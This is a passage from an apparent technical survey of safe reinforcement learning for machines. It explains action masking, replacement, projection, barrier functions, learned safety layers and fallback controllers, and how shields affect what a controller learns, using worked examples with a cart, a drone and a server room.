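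Masking a finite list of actions requires checking each one, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. This is trivial for a cart with three actions. A robot arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million possible actions, and at one microsecond per check, a complete mask would take ten seconds. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* notes that computing the mask can itself be the bottleneck.

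### Masking in Q-learning

*Q-learning* stores a value Q(s, a) for every state-action pair, which estimates the return if the controller takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state s′. The mask has to apply in two places. The controller must choose only among allowed actions, and the maximum must also run only over allowed actions.

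Filtering out unsafe actions only when the controller chooses, and not in the maximum of the Q-learning update, does not make the controller unsafe, but it can lead to a lower return. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. One route returns 3, but only through an unsafe state, and the only safe way off that route returns 1. Another route is safe throughout and returns 2. Ordinary Q-learning gives the first route the higher value, so the controller starts along it, the filter blocks the unsafe action, and the controller gets 1. If the maximum is also restricted to allowed actions, the return of 3 never enters the values of earlier states, and the controller takes the route that returns 2.

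In that example, the learner had an accurate value for the unsafe route. On a real machine with a working mask, it would not have one, because the cart never accelerates at five metres and the value of doing so never changes from its initial setting. If that initial value is too high, an unrestricted maximum passes the overestimate back to every state from which the cart can reach that point.

Restricting the maximum to allowed actions adds some computation. Many versions of Q-learning store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, and the algorithm of Kalweit and colleagues calculates the allowed actions in the next state each time it uses a stored step. If the safety function is slow, it would make sense to calculate the allowed actions once and store them with the step.

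### Replacing an unsafe choice

Many machines have infinitely many possible actions, such as a motor that can apply any torque within its limits, so nobody can check them one by one. An engineer could allow only a few fixed settings, but Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Excluding the Irrelevant* that this may rule out the best policy. Action replacement works without this restriction because it checks only the action the policy has chosen. If the safety function returns 1, the shield passes the action on. Otherwise, it executes a substitute.

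There are two common substitutes for a labelled action. One is a random action, drawn with equal probability from the allowed set. Drawing from that set is easy if it is a finite list but can be hard if it is a continuous range. The other is the action of a *fallback controller*, a simple controller known to be safe, such as one that always brakes. A fallback controller requires no search, however many actions the machine has. According to Krasowski and colleagues, it is the only feasible option when there is no time to construct the allowed set during operation.

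Neither substitute depends on the action the learner chose. If a drone chooses to pass a tree slightly too closely on the left, a random substitute may send it to the right, and a fallback controller may stop it in the air. Some methods stay closer to the learner's choice. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner submits a ranked list of actions, and a shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and others that draws several random actions close to the unsafe one, checks them and executes the closest safe one. If none is safe, a fallback controller takes over.

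### Projecting onto the nearest allowed action

Action projection looks for the smallest correction. Given the learner's choice a, it solves the problem

minimise ½‖â − a‖² over all actions â with φ(s, â) = 1.

This requires a measure of distance between actions. Torques and speeds have an obvious one, but a list such as "open the valve, start the pump, sound the alarm" does not. For the cart, one can count accelerating as +1, coasting as 0 and braking as −1, so the nearest allowed action to accelerating is coasting. At five metres and speed two, the different methods turn the same policy into quite different behaviour:

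| Method | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement by a random allowed action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement by braking | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Projection | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

On a continuous range, the condition φ(s, â) = 1 has to take a form that an optimisation program can handle. One such form is a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The constraint is that h may shrink only in proportion to its current size:

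rate of change of h ≥ −k h, with some constant k > 0.

Far from danger, this permits almost anything. At the edge, where h is zero, the action must not reduce h any further.

For the continuously moving cart, a suitable h is d − v²/(2b), the distance that would remain if the cart braked fully now. Suppose it moves at v = 4 metres per second, its brakes can slow it at b = 2 metres per second squared, and k is 1 per second. With acceleration a, h changes by −4 − 2a metres per second, so the constraint becomes a ≤ (h − 4)/2. Eight metres from the wall, h is 4 and the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate. At six metres it must brake with at least half its strength, and at four metres with full strength. If the learner chooses an acceleration of 1 at these three distances, the constraint lowers it to 0, −1 and −2 respectively. A larger k would let the cart keep its speed for longer and brake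 harder later.

If the action's effect on the machine is linear, as it is here, the projection is a *quadratic program*, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. But finding h is not trivial, especially when obstacles move, as Krasowski and colleagues note. The constraint also covers only a single instant, so a controller that holds each action for half a second may need an extra margin.

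*Model predictive control* provides another form of the constraint. It plans several steps ahead, executes the first step and then plans again. For projection, it searches for the action closest to the learner's choice that starts a plan avoiding all unsafe states and ending in a control invariant set. If the optimisation fails at the next step, the controller follows the rest of the previous plan as a backup until it reaches that set or finds a new solution. For instance, a step-by-step cart that has just accelerated at six metres would start to brake as planned.

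A projected action usually lies exactly on the boundary of the allowed set, where a small rounding error can make it unsafe or leave the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues had this problem in their experiments. They also found that an action on the boundary often leads to a state with a smaller allowed set, so a few unsafe choices in a row can leave the controller with very few allowed actions. They suggest that future methods could project to a point slightly inside the boundary.

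There may also be more than one nearest action. A drone heading straight for a tree could avoid it by turning equally far left or right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) avoid such ties in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* by assuming that the allowed set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. They call this a mild assumption because engineers often construct convex sets anyway. For the drone, however, a convex set would have to leave out the turns to one side of the tree, even if that side offered the better route.

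### A safety layer learned from records

Most of these constraints need an engineer who knows the machine's equations. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) instead learn constraints from recorded data. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where operators have plenty of logs but nobody can describe mathematically how the people and programs in charge made their decisions. Their method needs only single steps from these logs, each with a state, an action and the next state.

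For each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature c with the limit C, they assume that an action changes it in a straight line:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

The vector g(s) contains the effect of each part of the action on the temperature. A small neural network calculates it from the state, so the effects can differ between states. Within one state, doubling the action doubles the change. The projection finds the action a closest to the learner's choice μ that keeps c(s) + g(s) · a from exceeding C.

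This has a simple solution because the boundary of the allowed set is a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two controls). The shortest way from a point to a line is at a right angle, and g points at a right angle to this one. The corrected action is therefore a = μ − λg, for some number λ. Inserting this into the constraint and requiring the temperature to land exactly on the limit gives

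λ = (c(s) + g · μ − C) / (g · g).

If this number is negative, the original choice was already safe, and λ is set to zero.

Suppose a server room is at 26 degrees, with a limit of 27. The controller can save electricity by turning down the fans, which adds 1 degree per unit, or the chilled water, which adds 2 degrees per unit. The learner's proposed action turns both down by 0.5, for a predicted temperature of 27.5 degrees. The excess is 0.5 degrees and g · g is 1² + 2² = 5, so λ is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The safety layer reduces the change to the fans by 0.1 and the change to the water by 0.2, because the water has twice the effect on temperature. The new action is (0.4, 0.3), and the predicted temperature is exactly 27 degrees.

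The calculation takes three lines of code and almost no time, but it relies on several simplifications. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at any moment, but in the corner of a room, a robot moving away from one wall could hit the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging such limits into one, for example by using the distance to the nearer wall, but they tried this only briefly and on their simplest task. The formula also ignores how far the controls can move, so its output can require more cooling than the plant can deliver.

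A one-step prediction can also miss delayed dangers, so Dalal and colleagues use stricter limits than the real ones. In one of their simulated tasks, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the safety layer began correcting its speed when it left the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The simulated objects in their four tasks never violated the real limits during training. Still, a learned model with a hand-picked margin cannot guarantee safety, because its prediction could be off by more than the margin in some states.

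The safety layer's performance also depends on its training data. In the experiments, this data came from a thousand runs of random actions per task, and each run ended if it violated a limit. Choosing a new random action at every step produced a better safety layer than holding one random action for a whole run, even though holding one action gave more accurate predictions. Few plant operators would permit random actions, and their ordinary logs probably contain much less variety. Dalal and colleagues leave other kinds of training data to future work.

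### Masking a continuous range

Masking can also work without a list. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the learner's whole range of actions to fit into the allowed range:

ã = (a − min A) × (width of allowed range / width of full range) + min Aφ,

where A is the full range and Aφ the allowed one. If the full range is [−1, 1] and the allowed range is [−0.4, 0.4], this simply multiplies every choice by 0.4. The learner's output then means a share of whatever is currently allowed, like an accelerator pedal that becomes less sensitive near the wall.

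With several controls, this formula requires an allowed range for each one that does not depend on the others, and often there is none. In a drone with two rotors, the sum of the two thrusts lifts it and the difference turns it, so the safe setting for one rotor depends on the other. Suppose that both controls run from −1 to 1 and that an action is safe if their absolute values add up to at most 0.5. The allowed set is then a diamond, and the largest rectangle inside it with sides parallel to the axes covers only half its area, so the rescaling formula would exclude half of the safe actions.

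The *ray mask* of Stolz and colleagues removes this restriction. It draws a ray from the centre c of the allowed set through the learner's choice a and moves the choice along that ray:

ã = c + (λ_allowed / λ_full) (a − c).

Here λ_allowed and λ_full are the distances along the ray from the centre to the edge of the allowed set and to the edge of the full range. In the example, the choice (0.6, 0.3) lies 60 per cent of the way to the edge of the full square. The ray mask moves it to (0.2, 0.1), which is 60 per cent of the way to the edge of the diamond.

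The ray mask maps each of the policy's choices to a different point in the allowed set, and it can reach every point in that set. Stolz and colleagues use this to show that the policy gradient keeps its usual form. Squeezing the range changes each action's probability density by a factor that depends only on the geometry and not on the policy's parameters, so the factor drops out of the gradient. A programmer can therefore apply the ray mask to the policy's output without changing the learning rule.

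They also propose two other masks. The *generator mask* has the policy choose a point in a simple box and uses a matrix to map the box onto the allowed set. The *distributional mask* removes the part of the policy's distribution outside the allowed set and scales up the rest, much like masking a finite list. It stays closest to the original policy, but the resulting distribution has no simple formula, so the program has to find each action with a long random walk inside the set. On a simulated walker with six controls, the distributional mask took about 170 times as long as running without a mask, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

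Ray masking needs a convex allowed set with a known centre and edge. It cannot handle the drone that may pass a tree on either side, because the allowed set has two separate parts. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that approximating the set can take a lot of computation if nobody has specified it in advance. *X-Safe* (2026), a method for robot arms, uses the arm's current position as the centre, so a correction shortens the intended movement without changing its direction.

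### The same choices under each method

Suppose again that the full range is [−1, 1] and the allowed range is [−0.4, 0.4].

| Learner's choice | Random replacement | Projection | Rescaling or ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | anything from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | anything from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Replacement and projection leave the safe choice of 0.3 unchanged, whereas rescaling reduces it to 0.12. The learner can still execute 0.3 under rescaling, but only by choosing 0.75. Since the allowed range changes with the state, the same choice can result in a different executed action a moment later.

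Projection changes both 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.4, and both earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 0.5 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Projection also concentrates actions at the edges of the allowed range. If an untrained policy chooses evenly from the full range, 60 per cent of its executed actions will be exactly 0.4 or −0.4. Random replacement and rescaling would both spread them evenly over the allowed range.

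Krasowski and colleagues found that masking is easy to implement for a finite list of actions, and that replacement is the easiest method for continuous actions. They advise against projection unless a barrier function or a predictive controller is already available. Their advice is based on two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a drone, but the reasons for it, such as failed optimisations at the boundary, would also apply to larger machines.

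### When no allowed action remains

A controller that starts in the closed safe set always has an allowed action as long as its model and sensors are accurate. If either is inaccurate, or if the machine starts outside that set, the controller may have no allowed action.

Most of the methods fail when every action is labelled unsafe. Random replacement has no actions to draw from, projection has no solution, and rescaling has no target range. Masking with a large negative number is worse because it fails without reporting an error. If all three of the cart's actions have a score of −10⁸, the softmax gives each a probability of one third, and the program picks an unsafe action at random. The program therefore has to check whether the set of allowed actions is empty before it applies the mask.

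For this reason, even methods that do not otherwise use a fallback controller need one. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing system that predicts all the space surrounding vehicles could occupy and masks every manoeuvre that would enter it. If no manoeuvre remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over and keeps a distance from the car in front. Dalal and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in industrial plants, where a cautious, less efficient controller takes over near the limits and runs until the system is well away from them.

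Engineers have to verify the fallback controller for the states where it will take over. Stopping is a good fallback for a cart on a track, but a drone that stops its rotors will fall. If the machine has already left the safe region, even the best fallback can only limit the damage. At two metres and speed three, the step-by-step cart hits the wall at speed three if it accelerates or coasts, but only at speed one if it keeps braking. A binary label does not capture this difference, so the fallback controller must not depend on the labels alone.

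### Where and when to run the check

Krasowski and colleagues state that safety is guaranteed only if the safety function sits between the learner and the machine. The learner changes with every update, so nobody can verify it once and rely on the result. Many real machines already have such a safety function. In *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019) give the examples of industrial robots and power grids, which reject forbidden commands or switch to an external controller. They also point out that a learner whose commands are rejected in this way cannot learn from its mistakes. The safety function should therefore at least report to the learner which action it executed.

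The check also has to come last, because many learning methods for continuous actions explore by adding random noise to the policy's output. If the program projects a choice to 0.4 and then adds noise of 0.05, the machine receives an unsafe 0.45. Markgraf and colleagues describe a method by Chen and others that projects the centre of the policy's distribution, draws a random action around it, and then projects again because the drawn action may violate the constraints. Masking can also let an unsafe action through, for example if a programmer lists the actions in one order in the mask and in another in the network. A separate check of the final action catches such errors and takes little computation because it only has to examine one action.

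Finally, the check has to finish within the *control cycle*, the time between reading the sensors and sending the next command. If a cart moves at 4 metres per second and its safety function takes 0.3 seconds, the cart travels 1.2 metres before the result arrives. As with late sensor readings, the controller can correct for this by calculating the state forward, but only if the delay has a known upper limit. An optimisation that usually takes five milliseconds but occasionally takes a second is too slow for a half-second cycle.

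If the states and actions are finite, an engineer can compute all the labels in advance, and the check is a quick table look-up. With continuous states this is often impossible, so the program has to run the safety function during operation and set a deadline for it. If no verdict has arrived by then, the program must treat the action as unverified and either hand over to the fallback controller or continue with the last verified plan. This keeps the machine safe even if the check is often late, but the learner then hardly ever controls it.

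## How excluding actions changes what the controller learns

By blocking unsafe actions, a shield protects the machine from damage and limits the data the learner collects. This often speeds up learning, but it can also prevent the learner from finding the best way to do the task.

### Fewer actions to try

On the 20-metre track, the labels remove 30 of the cart's 252 state-action pairs, or about 12 per cent. A larger saving comes from runs that no longer end early. An untrained cart that hits the wall has to go back to the start, perhaps without ever having stopped at the mark, whereas a shielded cart carries on and has more chances to stop there.

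In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, shielded learners needed about as much training as unshielded ones, or less, and scored better at the beginning. The researchers attribute this partly to having fewer actions to choose from. They also survey other studies. In one by Cheng and others, barrier functions helped a learner improve faster on a pendulum and a car-following task. In another by Ceusters and others, shielded learners performed better at the start when controlling an energy system. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded learner sometimes learns more about its environment because it observes the effects of unsafe actions.

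If excluding unsafe actions speeds up learning, excluding useless ones should speed it up further. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) groups both kinds as non-permissible actions, meaning those that can never lead to the best expected return. For example, when the cart is stopped short of the mark, coasting and braking both leave it in place and incur a one-point penalty, so an engineer could exclude those two of its three actions in that state.

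Politowicz and colleagues treat useless and unsafe actions alike by assuming that every unsafe action earns the lowest possible reward and ends the run, so no optimal policy would include one. This assumption fits actions that cause a crash at the next step, but accelerating at a distance of five metres doesn't end the run immediately, so an engineer would have to recognise that delayed danger separately. The engineer writes the list of excluded actions by hand, using ranges of quantities such as distance and speed, and needs no model. The researchers say the resulting shield guarantees safety, but that is true only if the list contains every unsafe action. They report faster learning on three standard tasks. However, the controller may earn less reward if an engineer wrongly excludes an action as useless.

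### What a false alarm costs

Suppose an engineer distrusts the brakes at speed three, although they work fine, and labels accelerating from speed two as unsafe everywhere on the track. A cart that starts from rest at 20 metres could reach the mark in ten steps, with the speeds 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Limited to speed two, it needs twelve steps, so it loses two points on every trip, however long it trains.

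Learners usually correct their own mistakes. If the cart underestimates the value of accelerating, random exploration still makes it accelerate now and then, and the results gradually improve its estimate. With the label in place, the cart gets no evidence about speed three, however many trips it makes. An engineer could use the cart's data on braking from lower speeds to reconsider the label, but the learner cannot remove it.

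The number of false alarms is a poor measure of how much they limit the controller. If the engineer also forbids accelerating within three metres of the wall, a cart that has stopped at two metres can never reach the mark. This doesn't affect a trained cart, because its ten-step route never stops there. But a single false alarm on accelerating from rest at 20 metres would keep every cart at the start. Krasowski and colleagues give the similar example of a vehicle whose safety function is so cautious that the vehicle stays at the side of the road forever.

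### Which actions the learner practises

A shield changes how often the learner tries even the allowed actions. At five metres and speed two, a fallback controller that always brakes raises the cart's probability of braking from 0.2 to 0.7. The learner then collects more than twice as much data on braking as on coasting, although its own policy prefers coasting.

Projection concentrates choices on the boundary of the allowed actions, so a drone may practise flying at its limits far more than the gentler manoeuvres inside them. Replacing unsafe choices with random allowed actions avoids this concentration. It raises the probability of every allowed action by the same amount, which Krasowski and colleagues say encourages exploration but makes less use of what the controller has already learned.

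Masking unsafe actions preserves how often the learner tries each allowed action relative to the others, so a cart that coasted three times for every two times it braked will still do so. Replacing unsafe actions or projecting them onto the allowed set distorts exploration, but the distortion fades if the policy learns to propose allowed actions, because the shield then has less to correct.

### What to record after a correction

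With replacement and projection, the learner proposes one action and the machine executes another. The programmer has to decide which of them goes into the training data. Suppose the cart at five metres and speed two proposes to accelerate, and the shield makes it brake. It moves to four metres at speed one and loses the usual point. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step, shown here with a penalty of two points for each correction:

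| What the learner trains on | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | accelerate | −1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | accelerate | −3 |
| Executed action | brake | −1 |
| Both | accelerate, and separately brake | −3 for accelerating, −1 for braking |

In the first record, accelerating appears to slow the cart down. That is true of the cart and shield together, which is all the learner ever deals with, but not of the cart alone. Without the penalty, the learner would have no reason to stop proposing acceleration, because the shield turns it into a good action.

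The third record describes the cart correctly but contains no information about accelerating. It can also bias *on-policy* methods, which assume that their training data comes from the current policy. The policy's probability of braking was 0.2, but 70 per cent of the executed actions were braking. An on-policy method would attribute all of these actions to the policy and give braking too much weight. The third record is better suited to *off-policy* methods, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that did not come from the current policy.

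### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three kinds of shield on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor balanced a pendulum upright. In the other, a drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances of limited size. The pendulum has two state variables and one control, and the drone has six state variables and two controls. All the shields for a task used the same control invariant set, so differences in the results could not come from different definitions of safety.

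The experiments covered five algorithm variants: TD3 and SAC, which choose actions from a continuous range, DQN, which chooses from a list, and a version of PPO for each type of choice. Each configuration ran ten times with different random seeds. No shielded learner violated the safety rules, while the unshielded learners violated them during training, even after their performance had levelled off.

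On the drone task, replacement with random allowed actions earned more reward on average than projection or masking when the learners trained on the proposed action without a penalty. It also needed fewer corrections than projection. A constant penalty for each correction was enough to improve both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the shielded learners had their highest rewards and fewest corrections, and did better than the average unshielded learner. Training on the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, especially with PPO, an on-policy method. This is probably because replacement changes actions more than projection does, so the policy itself would seldom have chosen the executed action.

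The penalty worked, which is encouraging because it takes one line of code. However, Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may need careful tuning for other tasks and, like any other penalty, can have unintended effects.

The ranking of the three shields is less certain because both tasks are small, and the method for turning the invariant set into constraints on actions becomes too slow in higher dimensions. Krasowski and colleagues still expect the results to carry over to larger machines, because engineers often verify safety on a simplified model with few variables. This is reasonable for the safety function, but the learner would still have to learn to control the full machine.

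Masking was also at a disadvantage because, for continuous actions, the benchmark used the rescaling formula and required the full and allowed ranges to be boxes with the same centre. This version did well on the pendulum, which has only one control, but had mixed results on the drone. The ray mask came later, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how well masking can do today. The benchmark also measured intervention by counting corrected actions for replacement and projection, but by comparing the sizes of allowed sets for masking, so these numbers do not show whether masking interfered more or less than the other two.

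### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Projection benefited most from the penalty, and Markgraf and colleagues explain why by comparing two ways of connecting a projection to a learner. The first treats the projection as part of the environment, so the learner proposes an action and sees only the result. The second treats it as part of the policy, and the learning algorithm calculates how the executed action depends on the proposed one. The best achievable return is the same for both, but they can fail in different ways during training.

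Suppose the allowed range ends at 0.4, the best action is 0.2, and the policy currently proposes 0.9. Many algorithms for continuous actions train a *critic*, a network that estimates the return of each action, and then adjust the policy toward actions with higher estimates. If the projection is treated as part of the environment, every proposal above 0.4 has the same result. An accurate critic therefore gives the same estimate for every proposal between 0.4 and 1, so its gradient at 0.9 is zero and the policy doesn't move toward 0.2.

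If the projection is treated as part of the policy, the critic rates only executed actions. Its slope at 0.4 can show that a slightly lower action would be better. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies this slope by how much the executed action changes per unit change in the proposal. At a proposal of 0.9, that change is zero because 0.89 would also be projected to 0.4, so the update is again zero.

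With several controls, the algorithm loses the learning signal only at right angles to the boundary and can still improve the action along the boundary. At a corner, where two limits meet, it can lose the signal in both directions. But a real critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors may happen to move the policy back into the allowed range. The zero factor in the second arrangement does not depend on the critic, so Markgraf and colleagues expected more trouble with the projection inside the policy.

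Markgraf and colleagues compared projection in the environment with projection in the policy on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task with obstacles and the energy management of a building, with seven training runs per configuration. TD3, which proposes a single action in each state, often did better with the projection in the environment. Several of its runs with the projection in the policy failed to learn the harder tasks. The other algorithm, A2C, draws its actions at random and uses a critic that rates only states. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements produce identical updates for this combination, and the test results were also the same.

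A penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action restores the missing slope. At 0.9 the distance is 0.5, so with a weight of one the penalty is 0.25. At 0.8 the penalty is 0.16. The policy therefore moves down towards 0.4, and from there the ordinary reward leads it to 0.2. A constant penalty would be the same at 0.9 and 0.8. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties that grew with the correction often worked better than constant ones, including in flights with a real quadrotor.

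If the projection is part of the policy, a reward penalty alone cannot fix the zero factor. One remedy adds the squared distance directly to the policy's loss. This moves the proposal only as far as 0.4 and ignores corrections that the action will cause later. Markgraf and colleagues suggest a second critic that estimates the sum of all future penalties for a proposal. In their tests with TD3, the better of these two remedies always matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

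Penalties did not always help. In the navigation task, where the shortest safe route runs close to the obstacles, A2C did slightly worse with a penalty than without one. This makes sense if the best action is at the safety limit of 0.4. Without a penalty, a policy can propose anything above 0.4 and 0.4 will be executed. With a penalty, a policy that draws its actions at random around 0.4 is penalised for about half its proposals, and can avoid this only by moving away from the best action. The slower training would still be hard to justify unless the extra performance mattered, so the simple arrangement with a modest penalty is a sensible first choice.

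### Rarely allowed actions

An engineer might train a controller without a shield in a simulator, where crashes do no physical damage, and let penalties teach it what to avoid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also teach the controller to avoid the right action in states it has not yet visited.

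In one example, a corridor ends at a staircase. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so every update there lowers its probability. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so these updates also change the policy at the staircase. By the time the learner reaches the staircase, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

They prove this for a softmax policy whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features. If there are n actions and all start with equal probability, the probability of action a in the unvisited state s* after T updates is at most

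π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

K is the sum of the effects of the T updates. Each effect is larger if the learning rate is high, if the action looked bad in the visited states, and if those states share many features with s*. The proof requires that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in the visited states, and that the features overlap enough for each update to push in the same direction. With 43 actions, the action's probability in s* starts at about 0.023 and is at most 0.00016 once K reaches 5.

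Many algorithms add a bonus for keeping the policy random, which prevents any action's probability from falling to zero. But the guaranteed minimum can be extremely small. With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus weight of 0.01, it is e^(−10,000). A larger weight raises this minimum but slows learning.

In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, an unmasked learner's probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, the probability remained between about 0.5 and 1. The final scores were much closer. With one type of network, learners averaged 45.6 points with a mask and 43.9 without, and in an easier version of the game the unmasked learner finished slightly ahead. In these tests, suppression mainly delayed learning, but a long delay could be a serious problem where each step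 takes real time.

The robot with the glass from the opening example faces the same difficulty. It must rarely open its gripper, but it has to open it to put the glass down. If it loses points thousands of times for opening the gripper in mid-air, it may also become less likely to open it over the table. Penalizing each correction could have this effect even with a shield, because the learner still loses points for proposing the action. Neither the theorem nor the game experiments cover that case. Penalties helped in most of the projection tests, but none of those tasks depended on an action that was rarely allowed.

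### Removing the shield

Masking avoids suppression because it does not update the scores of labelled actions directly. This also means that the policy does not learn to avoid them. Suppose the cart's three scores at five metres start at 0.92 for accelerating, 0.41 for coasting and 0 for braking. After training with a mask, coasting has risen to 3 and braking has fallen to −2.6, while accelerating is still at 0.92. If someone removes the mask, the cart will accelerate with a probability of about 11 per cent. (In a neural network, the score for accelerating may also drift because of updates in other states, but nothing ensures that it drifts down.)

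Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from learners trained with one. In Craftax, the learner's score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In a simpler corridor game, the same type of learner fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.3. Many invalid actions in such games only waste a turn, so these scores show how much the learners depended on the mask rather than how dangerous their actions were. On a real machine, the same dependence could cause a crash.

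A network can be trained to predict which actions are valid while the correct mask is still available, and its predictions can then replace the mask. This could be useful where the correct mask is available in a simulator but not on the real machine. With the best version of this method, the Craftax learner scored 48.8 with the correct mask and 43.2 with the predicted one. The predictions were 99 per cent accurate, which is good enough for a game. But if that figure applies to each action separately, the predicted mask for a state with 43 actions would contain 0.43 errors on average, so it could not replace a verified safety function.

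A shield can also hide a gradual loss of safe behaviour. Anisimov and colleagues point out that a controller learning a new task may forget how to behave safely on the old one, and that nobody will notice as long as the shield corrects it. Recording the number of corrections would provide a useful warning sign.

### Limiting the updates instead

SafeAdapt, the method of Anisimov and colleagues, keeps the policy itself safe on the old task. It starts with a trained policy that already chooses an allowed action in every safety-critical state, and then proceeds in three steps:

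1. List every safety-critical state of the old task with its allowed actions.
2. Calculate a range for each of the network's parameters, such that every policy within these ranges is safe in all the listed states.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

The second step needs a test that works for infinitely many policies at once. Anisimov and colleagues add up the probabilities of the allowed actions. If a state has k allowed actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the most likely of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(k + 1), so the most likely action overall must be an allowed one.

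At five metres and speed two, the cart has two allowed actions, coasting and braking, so the threshold is two thirds. A policy that accelerates with probability 0.2 passes because the allowed actions add up to 0.8. A policy that accelerates with probability 0.35 and coasts with probability 0.6 fails because the allowed actions add up to only 0.65, even though its most likely action, coasting, is safe. The test can therefore reject a safe policy, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

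To check a whole range of policies at once, the program calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. If a parameter may lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and is multiplied by an input of 2, the product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The program carries these intervals through the network to obtain a lower limit for the total probability of the allowed actions, and searches for the largest parameter ranges that keep this limit above the threshold. The intervals become less precise with every layer, so the parameters of deep networks can change less during learning.

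In the Frozen Lake game, a learner trained on one arrangement of holes was retrained on another. After ordinary retraining, 10 per cent of its runs on the old lake were safe. A common method that discourages changes to important parameters raised this to 60 per cent, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100 per cent. All three methods solved the new lake perfectly. SafeAdapt's advantage was smaller in a second game, where the learner had to avoid poisoned apples. The other two methods chose safely in 93 per cent of the safety-critical states, and their runs never passed through the rest. On larger lakes, SafeAdapt kept its perfect safety record on the old task but lost a little performance on the new one.

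The guarantee covers only the old task, so it does not extend to holes in new places. It also holds only if the controller always takes its most likely action. The cart that accelerates with probability 0.2 passes the test, but if it samples its actions at random, as learners do when they explore, it will accelerate on about one visit in five. SafeAdapt can therefore preserve safe behaviour without a shield once learning is over, but a real machine still needs a shield while it learns.

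### Will the learner find the missed hazards?

A shield does not stop a dangerous action that carries no label. Because a learner searches for reward, it may find the unlabelled dangerous actions that increase its reward. This could happen with the cart that has the surging motor. If the cart loses 100 points for a crash, the hard approach still gains it two points on average, so it will crash on one trip in a hundred unless somebody labels that approach as unsafe.

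A learner can learn to avoid some missed hazards on its own. Accelerating at five metres always ends in a crash, so a learner that loses points for crashes would soon stop doing it, though only after wrecking some carts. Rare failures are harder to learn from. If a shortcut fails once in a thousand attempts, the learner has a 61 per cent chance of taking it 500 times without a crash, in which case its data contains only good results.

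A few unsafe state-action pairs missing from the labels can cause many dangerous actions. Suppose one pair in a thousand is a missed hazard of this kind. A controller that chose pairs at random would execute one every thousand steps on average. If the best ten-step route includes one, the trained controller executes it on every trip, or once every ten steps, which is a hundred times as often. An estimate based on random pairs could therefore greatly understate how often the trained controller will act dangerously.

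The experiments above do not measure this effect. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, the safety function never allows a dangerous action, so the learner has no errors to exploit. Markgraf and colleagues likewise assume that the allowed set is correct. The predicted masks of Zabounidis and colleagues contained errors, but the learners had trained with the correct mask and had no opportunity to exploit them.

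The navigation task supports one part of the argument. Its best safe route runs close to the obstacles, so reward draws the learner towards the edge of the allowed set, where even a small error in the boundary leaves some unsafe actions allowed. Researchers could easily test this directly in a simulator by computing the correct labels for a task, deleting a few at random, and counting how often the policy executes the pairs whose labels were deleted, before and after training.

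## Learning unsafe labels from failures, records and human answers

An engineer without a model of the machine cannot calculate which actions are dangerous. The most direct evidence is the damage an action causes, but collecting it means damaging at least one machine. Researchers try to limit the damage, either by letting failures happen where they do little harm or by asking people who recognise a danger when they see one.

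### Failures in a practice task

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL. The controller first trains on an easier version of its task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the target task while avoiding actions that turned out to be risky during this training. The engineer only has to supply a test that detects a failure after it happens, such as a robot falling over, which is much easier than listing the movements that make a robot fall.

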